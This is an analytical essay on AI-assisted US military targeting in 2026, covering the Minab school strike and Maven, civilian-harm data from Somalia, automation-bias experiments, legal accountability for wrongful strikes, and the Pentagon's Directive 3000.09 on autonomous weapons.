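Later counts of the dead are lower than earlier ones. In March, Iranian officials said that the strike had killed 168 children (Reuters, 2026), while the chair of the UN mission said it had killed more than 168 people, most of them schoolgirls (UN News, 2026). The Minab prosecutor's final count was 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The UN mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

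#### What the database missed

The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A *Washington Post* analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015 and the separate entrances to no later than early 2016. Erfan's summary of Bloomberg gives 2017 as the year the work was completed and mentions a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

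The main database still listed the site as military in February 2026, and CENTCOM used coordinates from it. By most of these datings, the information was at least nine years out of date. The missiles' flight probably took less than a couple of hours, so it added almost nothing to that delay. A drone with a perfect data link would have helped only if someone had looked at its video, recognised a school and had the authority to stop the strike.

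#### The findings and the role of AI

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had apparently not published its report by early December. Most of the public information about the findings comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to officials involved in the review. Erfan, EconoTimes, Crust News and the Russian daily Vedomosti (*Bloomberg*, 2026) all relay Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Erfan also overstates the findings in a headline announcing that the Pentagon blames AI. The officials named outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI.

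By their account, Maven took the site from the outdated records and recommended it as a target for the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted the recommendations too much, and some expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, and CENTCOM's team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. The addition suggests that software could have done what some of the staff thought it was already doing, though it is not an admission of fault.

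Others hold people responsible. According to Futurism, officials told the *New York Times* that bombing the school was "human error" regardless of how the military had selected the target. Semafor's sources took a similar view. Semafor noted that public information showed a school on the site, but reviewers with outdated records had little reason to doubt them unless they compared recent satellite photographs with older ones. General David Petraeus, a former head of CENTCOM, said in October that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision.

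These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack, and Petraeus accepted that AI had helped with targeting. A person could have made the final decision while relying on a recommendation that nobody had checked.

It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The database entry was wrong long before the war, and planners working by hand could have copied the same coordinates. The best argument that Maven made a difference is that it left less time to catch the error. When building a target list took hours, somebody had to handle each site and might have pulled up a recent image. Cutting the work to minutes removed some of those chances, and staff who expected Maven to flag problems had less reason to add checks of their own. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how the earlier process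 would have treated this site, and there is no public evidence about that.

The UN mission focused on the failure to check the target. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the US had "intentionally targeted" the building. By this the mission meant that the US had aimed at that building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. It did not find that anyone knew the building was a school. It described the mental element as recklessness, because the building was clearly identifiable and the failure to verify it was "beyond mere negligence". The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

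CENTCOM's approval process included a person, so by the Pentagon's account a human was in control. But whoever approved the target intended to destroy a military building, and the missiles destroyed a school. They hit the building they were aimed at. The officer lacked correct information about the target, which a quick, routine look at a recent photograph could have supplied.

### The strikes in Somalia

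One case cannot show whether AI makes approvals worse in general. Airwars tried to answer this question with a longer record from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven at an airbase in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi's study, published with The Intercept in November 2026, compared the US strikes Airwars had recorded in the two years before Maven's introduction with those in the two years after.

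Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Local sources reported civilians killed or injured in about one in seven of the earlier strikes and more than one in five of the later ones.

Most of the increase in deaths follows from the increase in strikes. Before Maven, there were 0.39 civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The actual minimum was 79, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths come from the larger number of strikes and 19 from the higher average number of deaths per strike. As Shabibi notes, one purpose of the software was to find more targets, so it may have contributed to the increase in strikes as well.

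The deadlier average is a fairly weak finding. The comparison is between about nine of 64 strikes (14%) and about 31 of 153 (20%), and with numbers this small, that difference could easily arise by chance. A single strike that kills many people can also greatly change the death count.

Around the same time, in March 2017, President Trump also reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that fewer agencies had to vet an attack, and that commanders could now attack anyone they deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas before the person also had to pose a threat to the United States.

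A man with experience of the strikes told *The Continent*, in *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, that crews normally had to meet five conditions before attacking in Afghanistan but fewer in Africa. He said "a lot of safeguards got left out". Looser rules would lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, which is the pattern Airwars found.

The timing also supports the rules as an explanation for at least the start of the increase. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an archived article by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reports at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the year before. Maven arrived near the end of Trump's first year, so it can hardly have caused most of that increase. The figure combines the two countries, so it does not show exactly when strikes in Somalia rose.

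However, the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the study's earlier period includes some strikes under the looser rules, which should have narrowed the gap between the two periods. Starting the comparison in March 2017 would handle this better, but it would leave only nine months of data without Maven.

The counts depend on local reporting, and journalists and human rights groups may have paid more attention to Somalia as the strikes increased. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary, gave 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while the US military had confirmed five. The study's two minimums total 104 deaths in four years, more than the summary's minimum of 91 for the whole campaign. The summary counted only deaths for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair or the US had confirmed responsibility, so the study presumably used a wider set of reports.

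Official figures are not clearly more reliable. In 2019, US Africa Command said that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. On the same day, Amnesty International alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians.

Shabibi's main claim is that there is no evidence AI has reduced civilian harm, as its advocates promised. He does not argue that Maven caused the deaths. He writes that other factors contributed and that firm conclusions are close to impossible because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Somali data support his main claim, since they would look quite different if Maven had made strikes dramatically more precise, although the looser rules could hide a modest benefit. A list of which strikes used Maven would allow a far better test,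 because researchers could compare strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can vary the machine's advice and keep everything else the same. But the experiments cannot reproduce the conditions of a command post, and most of their subjects have never approved a strike.

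*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment that resembles what reportedly happened at CENTCOM. Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid sometimes failed to announce an event that the gauges plainly showed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, and students with it to only 59%. Students with the aid relied on it to alert them, much as some of Maven's users expected the software to warn them about old intelligence.

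Later experiments have mostly tested bad advice rather than missing warnings. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft. They made a first choice, received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. How often people switched also depended on how difficult the task was and how the system's competence was described.

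This implies that training can help, but also that a short course might make things worse by teaching sceptics just enough to trust the system. The participants were members of the public, and officers who use Maven daily may behave differently.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published later in 2024. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided whether a target was an enemy, and then heard a robot's opinion before choosing whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed their decision most of the time when it did, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

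The experiment made people unusually dependent on the robot because they saw each image only for a moment and could not look again. An officer reviewing a building can ask for another photograph if there is time. The experiment is therefore most relevant to hurried decisions about ambiguous images and less relevant to decisions about a fixed target that staff have studied for weeks.

The AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her argument that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. The experiments support her general point, but they do not show how often this happens in US command posts, and nobody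 outside them seems to have measured it.

### Where the saved time goes

The military replies that faster processing can leave more time for judgment, because officers can concentrate on deciding whether to attack if software does the clerical work. Admiral Cooper's claim that AI cuts hours of work to seconds would then be an argument for human control.

Software that speeds up target preparation can give people more time to judge each target, but only if the number of targets doesn't rise too much. For example, a team with ten hours and ten targets that spends 50 minutes preparing each one has ten minutes left to judge it. If software cuts preparation to two minutes, the team has 58 minutes to judge each target. It could take on 50 targets and still have ten minutes for each, but if commanders ask for 100, it has only four minutes for each.

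The benefit therefore depends on how commanders use the time saved. In the Iran war they seem to have used much of it to pursue more targets. Feldstein told O'Connor that the military was using these systems mainly to generate "as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible", and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Erfan's account of the days before the assault fits this, since staff had less time per target than in earlier wars even though Maven had shortened the preparation.

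Commanders could also use the software to check targets. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. This check should easily flag the Minab school, because Google Earth already showed its outdoor play area.

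## Who answers when a strike kills the wrong people

The Pentagon holds that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for a strike, whatever software they used. This position does not settle what a prosecutor would have to prove against any of them, or whether a victim's family would receive anything.

### What the law requires

Killing a civilian in war is not automatically a crime. The law of war allows some civilian deaths in an attack on a military target if they are not excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and an honest mistake about the target is usually a defence. To prove a war crime, prosecutors must establish the accused person's state of mind. Human Rights Watch, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *HRW* after an Israeli attack on a Yemeni port, says serious violations are war crimes if people commit them "deliberately or recklessly".

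People are reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. Someone who carelessly fails to notice the risk is only negligent, which is not enough. The International Criminal Court is stricter still. It generally requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is ever enough. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, so in practice American troops would face American courts martial.

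The operator of a one-way drone will rarely meet this test. If headquarters sends coordinates for a radar site and the operator loads them correctly, the operator has no reason to suspect that the building is a clinic. It would be different if the operator saw children on the drone's video and let the attack go ahead. A data link therefore gives operators more legal exposure as well as more control. US military law also covers lesser faults than war crimes, such as dereliction of duty through neglect, and a superior can reprimand or remove a careless officer without a trial, which could end the officer's career.

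A **commander** can be guilty of giving a criminal order, which involves the same test of intent or recklessness. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that the commander knew or should have known subordinates were committing, which is called command responsibility. But a drone has no intentions and so cannot commit a crime, which means there is no crime its commander failed to prevent.

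Commanders might also plead that they had no time to check. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, argues that armed forces cannot use this excuse if they created the time pressure by choosing a faster, AI-enabled way of fighting. That seems right for the armed force as a whole, but it is harder on a major who had a minute per target because a general wanted a thousand strikes a day.

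The **developer** of faulty recognition software would almost never have intended a death, and may have finished the work years before the strike. Families could sue the company without proving criminal intent, but US courts generally protect military contractors that built a product to the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. Companies can also blame the data, as Palantir did after the Minab school strike.

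The **state** is the easiest to hold responsible, at least in theory. It is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a claimant need not prove which officer was reckless. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) distinguishes reparation, which a state owes for breaking international law, from amends, which it can offer after any strike, lawful or not. One of its examples is Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The paper attributes the disaster to human errors combined with misidentification by the ship's Aegis system. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. After eight years the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

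A settlement like that compensates families but does not establish which person was at fault.

### The accountability gap argument

Some philosophers and campaigners think autonomous weapons would make it impossible to find anyone responsible for a wrongful strike. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime, such as bombing enemy soldiers who were clearly trying to surrender. He rejected all three answers he considered.

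The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, and may have warned the buyer that it would sometimes choose badly. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer ordered the weapon into battle, but if it chose its own targets, those orders did not determine whom it attacked. The machine made the choice, but nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow also holds that people can fight a just war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

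Human Rights Watch made the legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015), published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It expected prosecutors to succeed against an operator or commander only rarely, such as when the person had deliberately used the weapon to commit a crime. It also argued that command responsibility would fail for the reason given above, and that immunity would block most civil suits against the US military and its contractors. Victims would also struggle to bring a case in a foreign country over a complicated machine.

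The two arguments apply to different weapons. Sparrow's concerns a sophisticated robot that acts for its own reasons, so blaming its commander would seem unfair. A drone that dives on anything matching a radar signal is closer to a landmine, and few people would say that a landmine's independence excuses whoever laid it. His argument therefore barely applies to any drone that might have flown over Iran in 2026. Human Rights Watch's argument requires only that nobody can foresee the weapon's individual attacks, which can be true of much simpler machines.

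### A lorry the commander never saw

The usual answer is that the commander who launches a weapon remains responsible for what it does. Officers already accept a similar risk with artillery, because a shell can land in the wrong place and they are still responsible for firing it.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search an area for missile launchers. The drone finds a lorry carrying a family's furniture, misidentifies it as a launcher and kills everyone in it. The commander never knew the lorry existed.

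Not having seen the lorry that was hit isn't much of an excuse for the commander, who chose to send a weapon that would mistake some lorries for launchers. The important question is how often it would do so. If the software misidentifies one lorry in 1,000 and the drone examines 200 lorries, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is about 18%. If the real error rate is one in 100, the chance is about 87%. These figures assume that the errors are independent and that no real launcher turns up first. A commander who heard only that the software was "99.9% accurate" could easily think the risk was negligible.

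Who is at fault then depends on what people knew:

- If staff had explained the 18% risk and said that families were fleeing along the road, the commander knowingly took a serious risk. Unless the launchers were an urgent threat, that looks reckless.
- If the commander heard "99.9%" and never asked about traffic, the failure looks negligent. It might cost the commander a job, but it would probably not be a war crime.
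- If the figure came from tests in a desert and the developer knew that the software did much worse on farmland, most of the blame moves to the developer, or to whoever accepted those tests.
- If the tests were sound, the roads were nearly empty and the lorry was a piece of very bad luck, perhaps nobody is at fault.

The reply works well in the first two cases. In the third, Human Rights Watch's 2026 briefing offers some help. The group argues that the rules on attacks assume an attacker can foresee how a weapon will perform, so using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate would break those rules even if it harmed no one. The briefing is about AI that supports targeting decisions rather than autonomous weapons, but the principle applies to any weapon. On that view, launching the drone without reliable test results was already unlawful. The state would be responsible for the violation,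 but a court still could not convict a commander who honestly believed the results.

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens) proposes that what remains of the gap could be closed if a sufficiently senior person agreed in advance to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines did. This could work for resignations, apologies and compensation, and it would give that person a strong reason to ask how the machines were tested. It would not work for prison sentences, because criminal courts punish people for their own fault rather than for responsibility they agreed to accept.

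Some wrongful deaths would have no culprit, partly because several people each made a small mistake. This can happen even when the weapon has no autonomy.

### The strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. It killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group.

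People controlled this strike throughout. The aircraft was a remotely piloted Reaper, and its crew and other personnel had followed the car for about eight hours. They believed Ahmadi was preparing a bombing. Airwars, which examined the military's investigation, found that they had read ordinary behaviour as suspicious. Ahmadi was driving around the city running errands. One official told investigators that he had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", but the containers held water.

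The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits an existing belief. That December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to discipline nobody.

Investigators knew who had watched the car and who had approved the missile, could interview those people, and had video, so none of the usual explanations for an accountability gap applies here. Requiring a human decision on every strike would therefore not guarantee that anyone answers for a mistake.

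The Kabul strike also differs from the gap Sparrow described, in which no one could fairly be blamed for an autonomous weapon's choice. After Kabul, Austin could have reprimanded or removed officers but decided not to. Autonomy could make superiors who are already reluctant to punish officers even less willing to do so, because they could also blame the machine.

Other strikes have involved similar errors. Airwars found declassified records of a strike on 11 May 2017 that US forces carried out because of how fast a vehicle was moving. Officials who reviewed the footage afterwards quickly saw that the two people killed were children. In a later case in Syria, US forces aiming at an al-Qaeda leader killed a civilian. Lawmakers wrote that an internal inquiry had again found "confirmation bias" in the choice of target, 3 News Now reported.

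### How the military assesses civilian deaths

Before anyone can be held responsible for a death, someone has to establish that US forces caused it. The Department of War's (the administration's name for the Defense Department) *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes the Pentagon's procedure. Reports of harm may come from aircrews, relatives, journalists or monitoring groups. Staff first try to match each one with a known US operation near that place and time. If they find none, they can recommend taking the report no further.

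If there is a match, a unit not directly involved in the attack reviews available evidence such as planning records, surveillance video, intelligence, news reports and sometimes witness accounts. It then decides whether US forces "more likely than not" caused the harm. Commanders can order a fuller investigation if a case is complex or may involve misconduct.

"More likely than not" is a far lower standard than a criminal court's, which is sensible because an assessment is meant to find out what happened rather than to convict anyone. The source of the evidence is a more serious weakness. Human Rights Watch complained that the reviewers of one strike in Syria seemed to have "relied upon the same incomplete information" as the people who carried it out (Arab News, *US military review of civilian casualties in Syria flawed*). If an outdated database caused a mistaken strike, checking the strike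 against the same database would make it look correct.

One official purpose of an assessment is to identify the causes of the harm, so it should cover any software that helped choose the target. Airwars has read hundreds of these assessments, including many of the more than 1,000 that the military released to the *New York Times* in 2022. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the assessments have not so far examined the technology used to select targets.

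### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The same investigation, conducted with The Independent, describes a case where this omission mattered. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car a few metres from Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His brother Anmar had to identify his remains.

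Later that month, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian that night. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) does not name him, but Airwars matched its entry to al-Rawi. Airborne sensors had a clear view of the strike in good weather. Nobody from the unit interviewed witnesses or visited the site. A payment to the family was "under consideration". They received a letter of condolence, but Anmar told Airwars that no money ever came.

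When the journalists asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson said that, after a comprehensive investigation, there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

Both answers can be true only if the first is weak evidence that AI was not used. An investigation would find no indication of AI if nobody used it, but also if nobody recorded its use or asked about it. The second answer suggests that CENTCOM, which carried out the strike, could not establish two years later whether software had helped to choose the target. Moore was speaking about the strikes as a group, so this does not show that Maven picked out the car, and the question mark in Airwars' title is fair.

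Good video did not help with this. It could show investigators who died and how, but not why the car was on the list.

### The August 2026 casualty report

Congress requires the Pentagon to report each year on civilians it has killed. The August 2026 report covered 2025, so it excluded the current campaign against Iran. In it, the Pentagon acknowledged that three strikes in Yemen had killed 153 civilians and injured 243. Two of the strikes, on the port of Ras Isa (80 killed) and on a migrant detention centre near Saada, caused almost all of the deaths.

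For Saada, the table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, while the text below it lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The totals add up only with the table's figures, so the text is presumably wrong, which is a careless mistake in a document meant to count the dead.

No one from the units involved interviewed witnesses or visited the sites, because the area was contested. The Pentagon decided that payments to the families were "not appropriate" in all three cases and did not explain why. It was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen and three in Africa. Thompson and colleagues point out that a Saudi-led coalition had bombed the same detention complex a few years earlier with a US weapon, so the military had reason to know who was inside. Such a fact could distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake, but it is missing from the report's short entry on the strike.

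Outside reactions were mostly harsh. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) disputed the Pentagon's claim to "a strong record of compliance with the law of war". The group had earlier called the Ras Isa attack an apparent war crime. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) praised the practice of publishing such a report, which few other countries do. But Airwars had counted at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the Yemen campaign, and had itself referred all three acknowledged incidents to the military.

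US Southern Command told Congress that none of its strikes in 2025 had killed civilians, although it had been attacking boats whose crews the administration calls "narco-terrorists". Government officials told Turse (2026, *Total Whitewash*) that the report was "sickening" and a "joke". In October, Zahn (2026, *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*) wrote that the military had still not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

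### Who is left to investigate

The next report should cover Iran, but far fewer people are available to work on it. The Pentagon set up its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2022, partly because of the Kabul strike. Early in 2025 Hegseth asked senior commanders about cutting it, and none wanted to abolish it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation. CENTCOM's leaders warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". By the start of the Iran war, the programme's staff had shrunk from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. CENTCOM's team was down to one person, although its leaders had said they needed at least nine. It once had 16 members according to the investigation, or ten according to Bloomberg.

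The specialist centre that supports the commands shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites officials who said the remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant might help the team get through its backlog, but reviewers who trust it too readily would repeat the kind of error they are supposed to find.

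The Pentagon's watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), reported in May that the department had not fully met any of the programme's 11 objectives by the deadline. The Army had stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with a policy that federal law requires, and asked for a plan to fix this. The Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that a plan was needed. Just Security published an article arguing that the Pentagon is already violating federal law.

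On the day the findings came out, the commander of the Iran war said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) noted that the abandoned database could have helped corroborate them. Airwars quotes Hegseth's testimony to Congress the same month that no country "takes more measures" to minimise civilian harm.

The cuts may be partly reversed. In April Elbridge Colby, the policy chief, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him. The plan had not taken effect when ProPublica described it in August.

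Other changes affect who decides to strike. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration had lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force and widened the categories of target. A junior officer who approves a strike under looser rules is less likely to have broken them, and the people who loosened the rules are further from the event.

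### When the drone leaves no video

Even a fully staffed office would have trouble investigating strikes by some one-way drones, which are destroyed on impact and can't film the aftermath. A Reaper can stay overhead after it fires and film the result, and the recording may be useful for years. In 2025, US Africa Command used new methods to re-examine footage of an April 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, and conducted more interviews. It found that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child it had already acknowledged.

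A one-way drone destroys its camera and computer when it hits, so the only data that survives is what it transmitted beforehand, and without a working link it can't transmit any. Small Wars Journal warns that this loss of evidence would make it hard to establish who was responsible for an attack or whether it was legal, and easy for a government to deny a violation.

How much this matters depends on the crew's orders. If a drone flew to fixed coordinates, investigators can ask the officer who approved the target what they knew. If it was searching for a launcher, investigators would not have the images that the software analysed. They could rerun the software on other pictures of lorries, which they could not do with a tired analyst's judgment, but they could not test it on the images of the lorry it attacked. They might never learn whether the drone misread the image, suffered a fault or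 hit something else on its way down.

The assessment might not get that far, because it starts by matching a report of harm to a known US operation. Africa Command dismissed four of the five reports it closed in 2024 because it could not match them to any attack. A family in Iran could correctly report the village and hour of a strike, and American staff might still have no record that one of their drones exploded there.

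The family's best evidence would then be the wreckage, as it was for investigators in Zaporizhzhia. But Iran's government would probably have it, and under the Pentagon's procedure, assessors are supposed to consider the possibility of disinformation from adversaries.

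## The rules the Pentagon sets for itself, and their revision in 2026

The Pentagon's main rules for building and using drones that might choose their own targets are in Directive 3000.09. The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires most autonomous weapons to pass a review, but it doesn't ban any weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, so LUCAS may never have needed one.

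### Two rounds of approval

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before forces can use it in operations, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

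In the first round, the officials check the design and the plans. The weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its design must account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. In the second round, they require realistic tests, trained operators and a full legal review. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

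An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially. A drone approved for hunting radars in a desert would probably need one before it could hunt lorries in a city.

The directive's testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and check that safety features still work after software changes. The directive sets no maximum error rate. It aims for "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks and has the research chief oversee how minimum thresholds are set.

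A weapon must be designed to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, to break off or get further input from an operator. Suppose a drone is searching a marked square for missile launchers when jamming cuts both its satellite navigation and its data link. Once it can no longer tell whether it is inside the square, a plain reading of the rule requires it to give up the attack, because it can't reach an operator.

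### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming electronics

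The two defensive exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The directive does not explain how to treat a speedboat with a crew.

None of the last three exemptions fits a drone that flies into Iran and blows up a building. So unless LUCAS has a waiver, it either counts as semi-autonomous or needs approval from all those officials.

In a case of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The testing rules, the separate legal review requirement, and the rule that the design must allow for human judgment still apply. But the deputy secretary alone can exempt a weapon from the reviews, and a command at war could claim urgent need on almost any day. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the Pentagon to publish it.

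It is unclear whether any weapon has gone through the full process. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or the department had waived the review. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had triggered the complete process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. But in September 2023, after the revision, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system" (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)).

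### How the rules would apply to LUCAS

The Pentagon has not disclosed how it classified LUCAS. The table shows how the 2023 text would apply to several ways crews might use such a drone. It does not account for waivers.

| Intended use | Likely class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to coordinates that an officer has approved | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Circle until an operator picks a target on the video, then home in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
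| Search an area and attack any radar of a certain type | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Wait for an operator's choice, but pick a target alone if jamming cuts the link | Autonomous, because one of its modes is | Yes, twice |

Developers could truthfully describe the drone in the fourth row as having a human in the loop, since an operator would choose the target whenever the link worked. It would still need both approvals, because the exemption covers only weapons with no intended autonomous mode.

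The label depends on intended use, though, so a drone in the second row could skip the review even if its software had a dormant function for choosing targets. The directive aims to prevent misuse by making commanders responsible. CENTCOM may not use or modify a semi-autonomous weapon to work autonomously without specific approval, unless one of the other exemptions applies. A crew that switched on such a function over Iran would have broken this rule, but the directive specifies no penalty.

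Rapid development does not remove the need for the second approval. "Fielding" covers any operational use, including of prototypes, so the Pentagon could not have avoided the rule by rushing LUCAS into service as an experiment.

The rules are weaker on who decides whether a review is necessary, because the first judgment comes from an organisation that wants the weapon in service. The armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies submit their own weapons. A working group of officials from across the department can advise them on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only if they ask.

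That matters most for software updates. Hivemind, the swarm software that the Pentagon chose for LUCAS in May, would need no senior review if it only divided officer-approved targets among the drones. If an update let the drones attack something an officer had not approved, the directive would treat LUCAS as a modified weapon that needed both approvals. Someone in the programme would have to recognise that the update had this effect, even if it only let the software replace a destroyed target with a similar one nearby.

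The Department of Defense expects officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. If LUCAS is officially semi-autonomous, a document saying so probably exists.

### A human "always in the loop"

An unnamed Pentagon official told NOTUS that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that operators have always been in the loop.

The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human "in the loop". The phrase appears nowhere in the text, and the policy's review process exists to let officials approve weapons that select and attack targets without further input from an operator. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier version. Horowitz complained in 2025 that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders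 often cited this non-existent requirement.

The standard requires weapons to be designed to "allow" people to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Just Security notes that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the standard as deliberately vague, since the right amount of judgment depends on where and how forces use the weapon. For example, an officer who orders a drone to spend two hours hunting one type of radar over empty desert has exercised judgment about the area, the time and the type of target. The three reviewers could decide that this was enough, even though nobody would choose the particular radar.

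The official may have meant to describe what happens in practice. If no autonomous attack weapon has passed the review and nobody has used a waiver, people have chosen the targets in every authorised attack. But "always" is too strong, because some older defensive systems can fire automatically while their crews only supervise.

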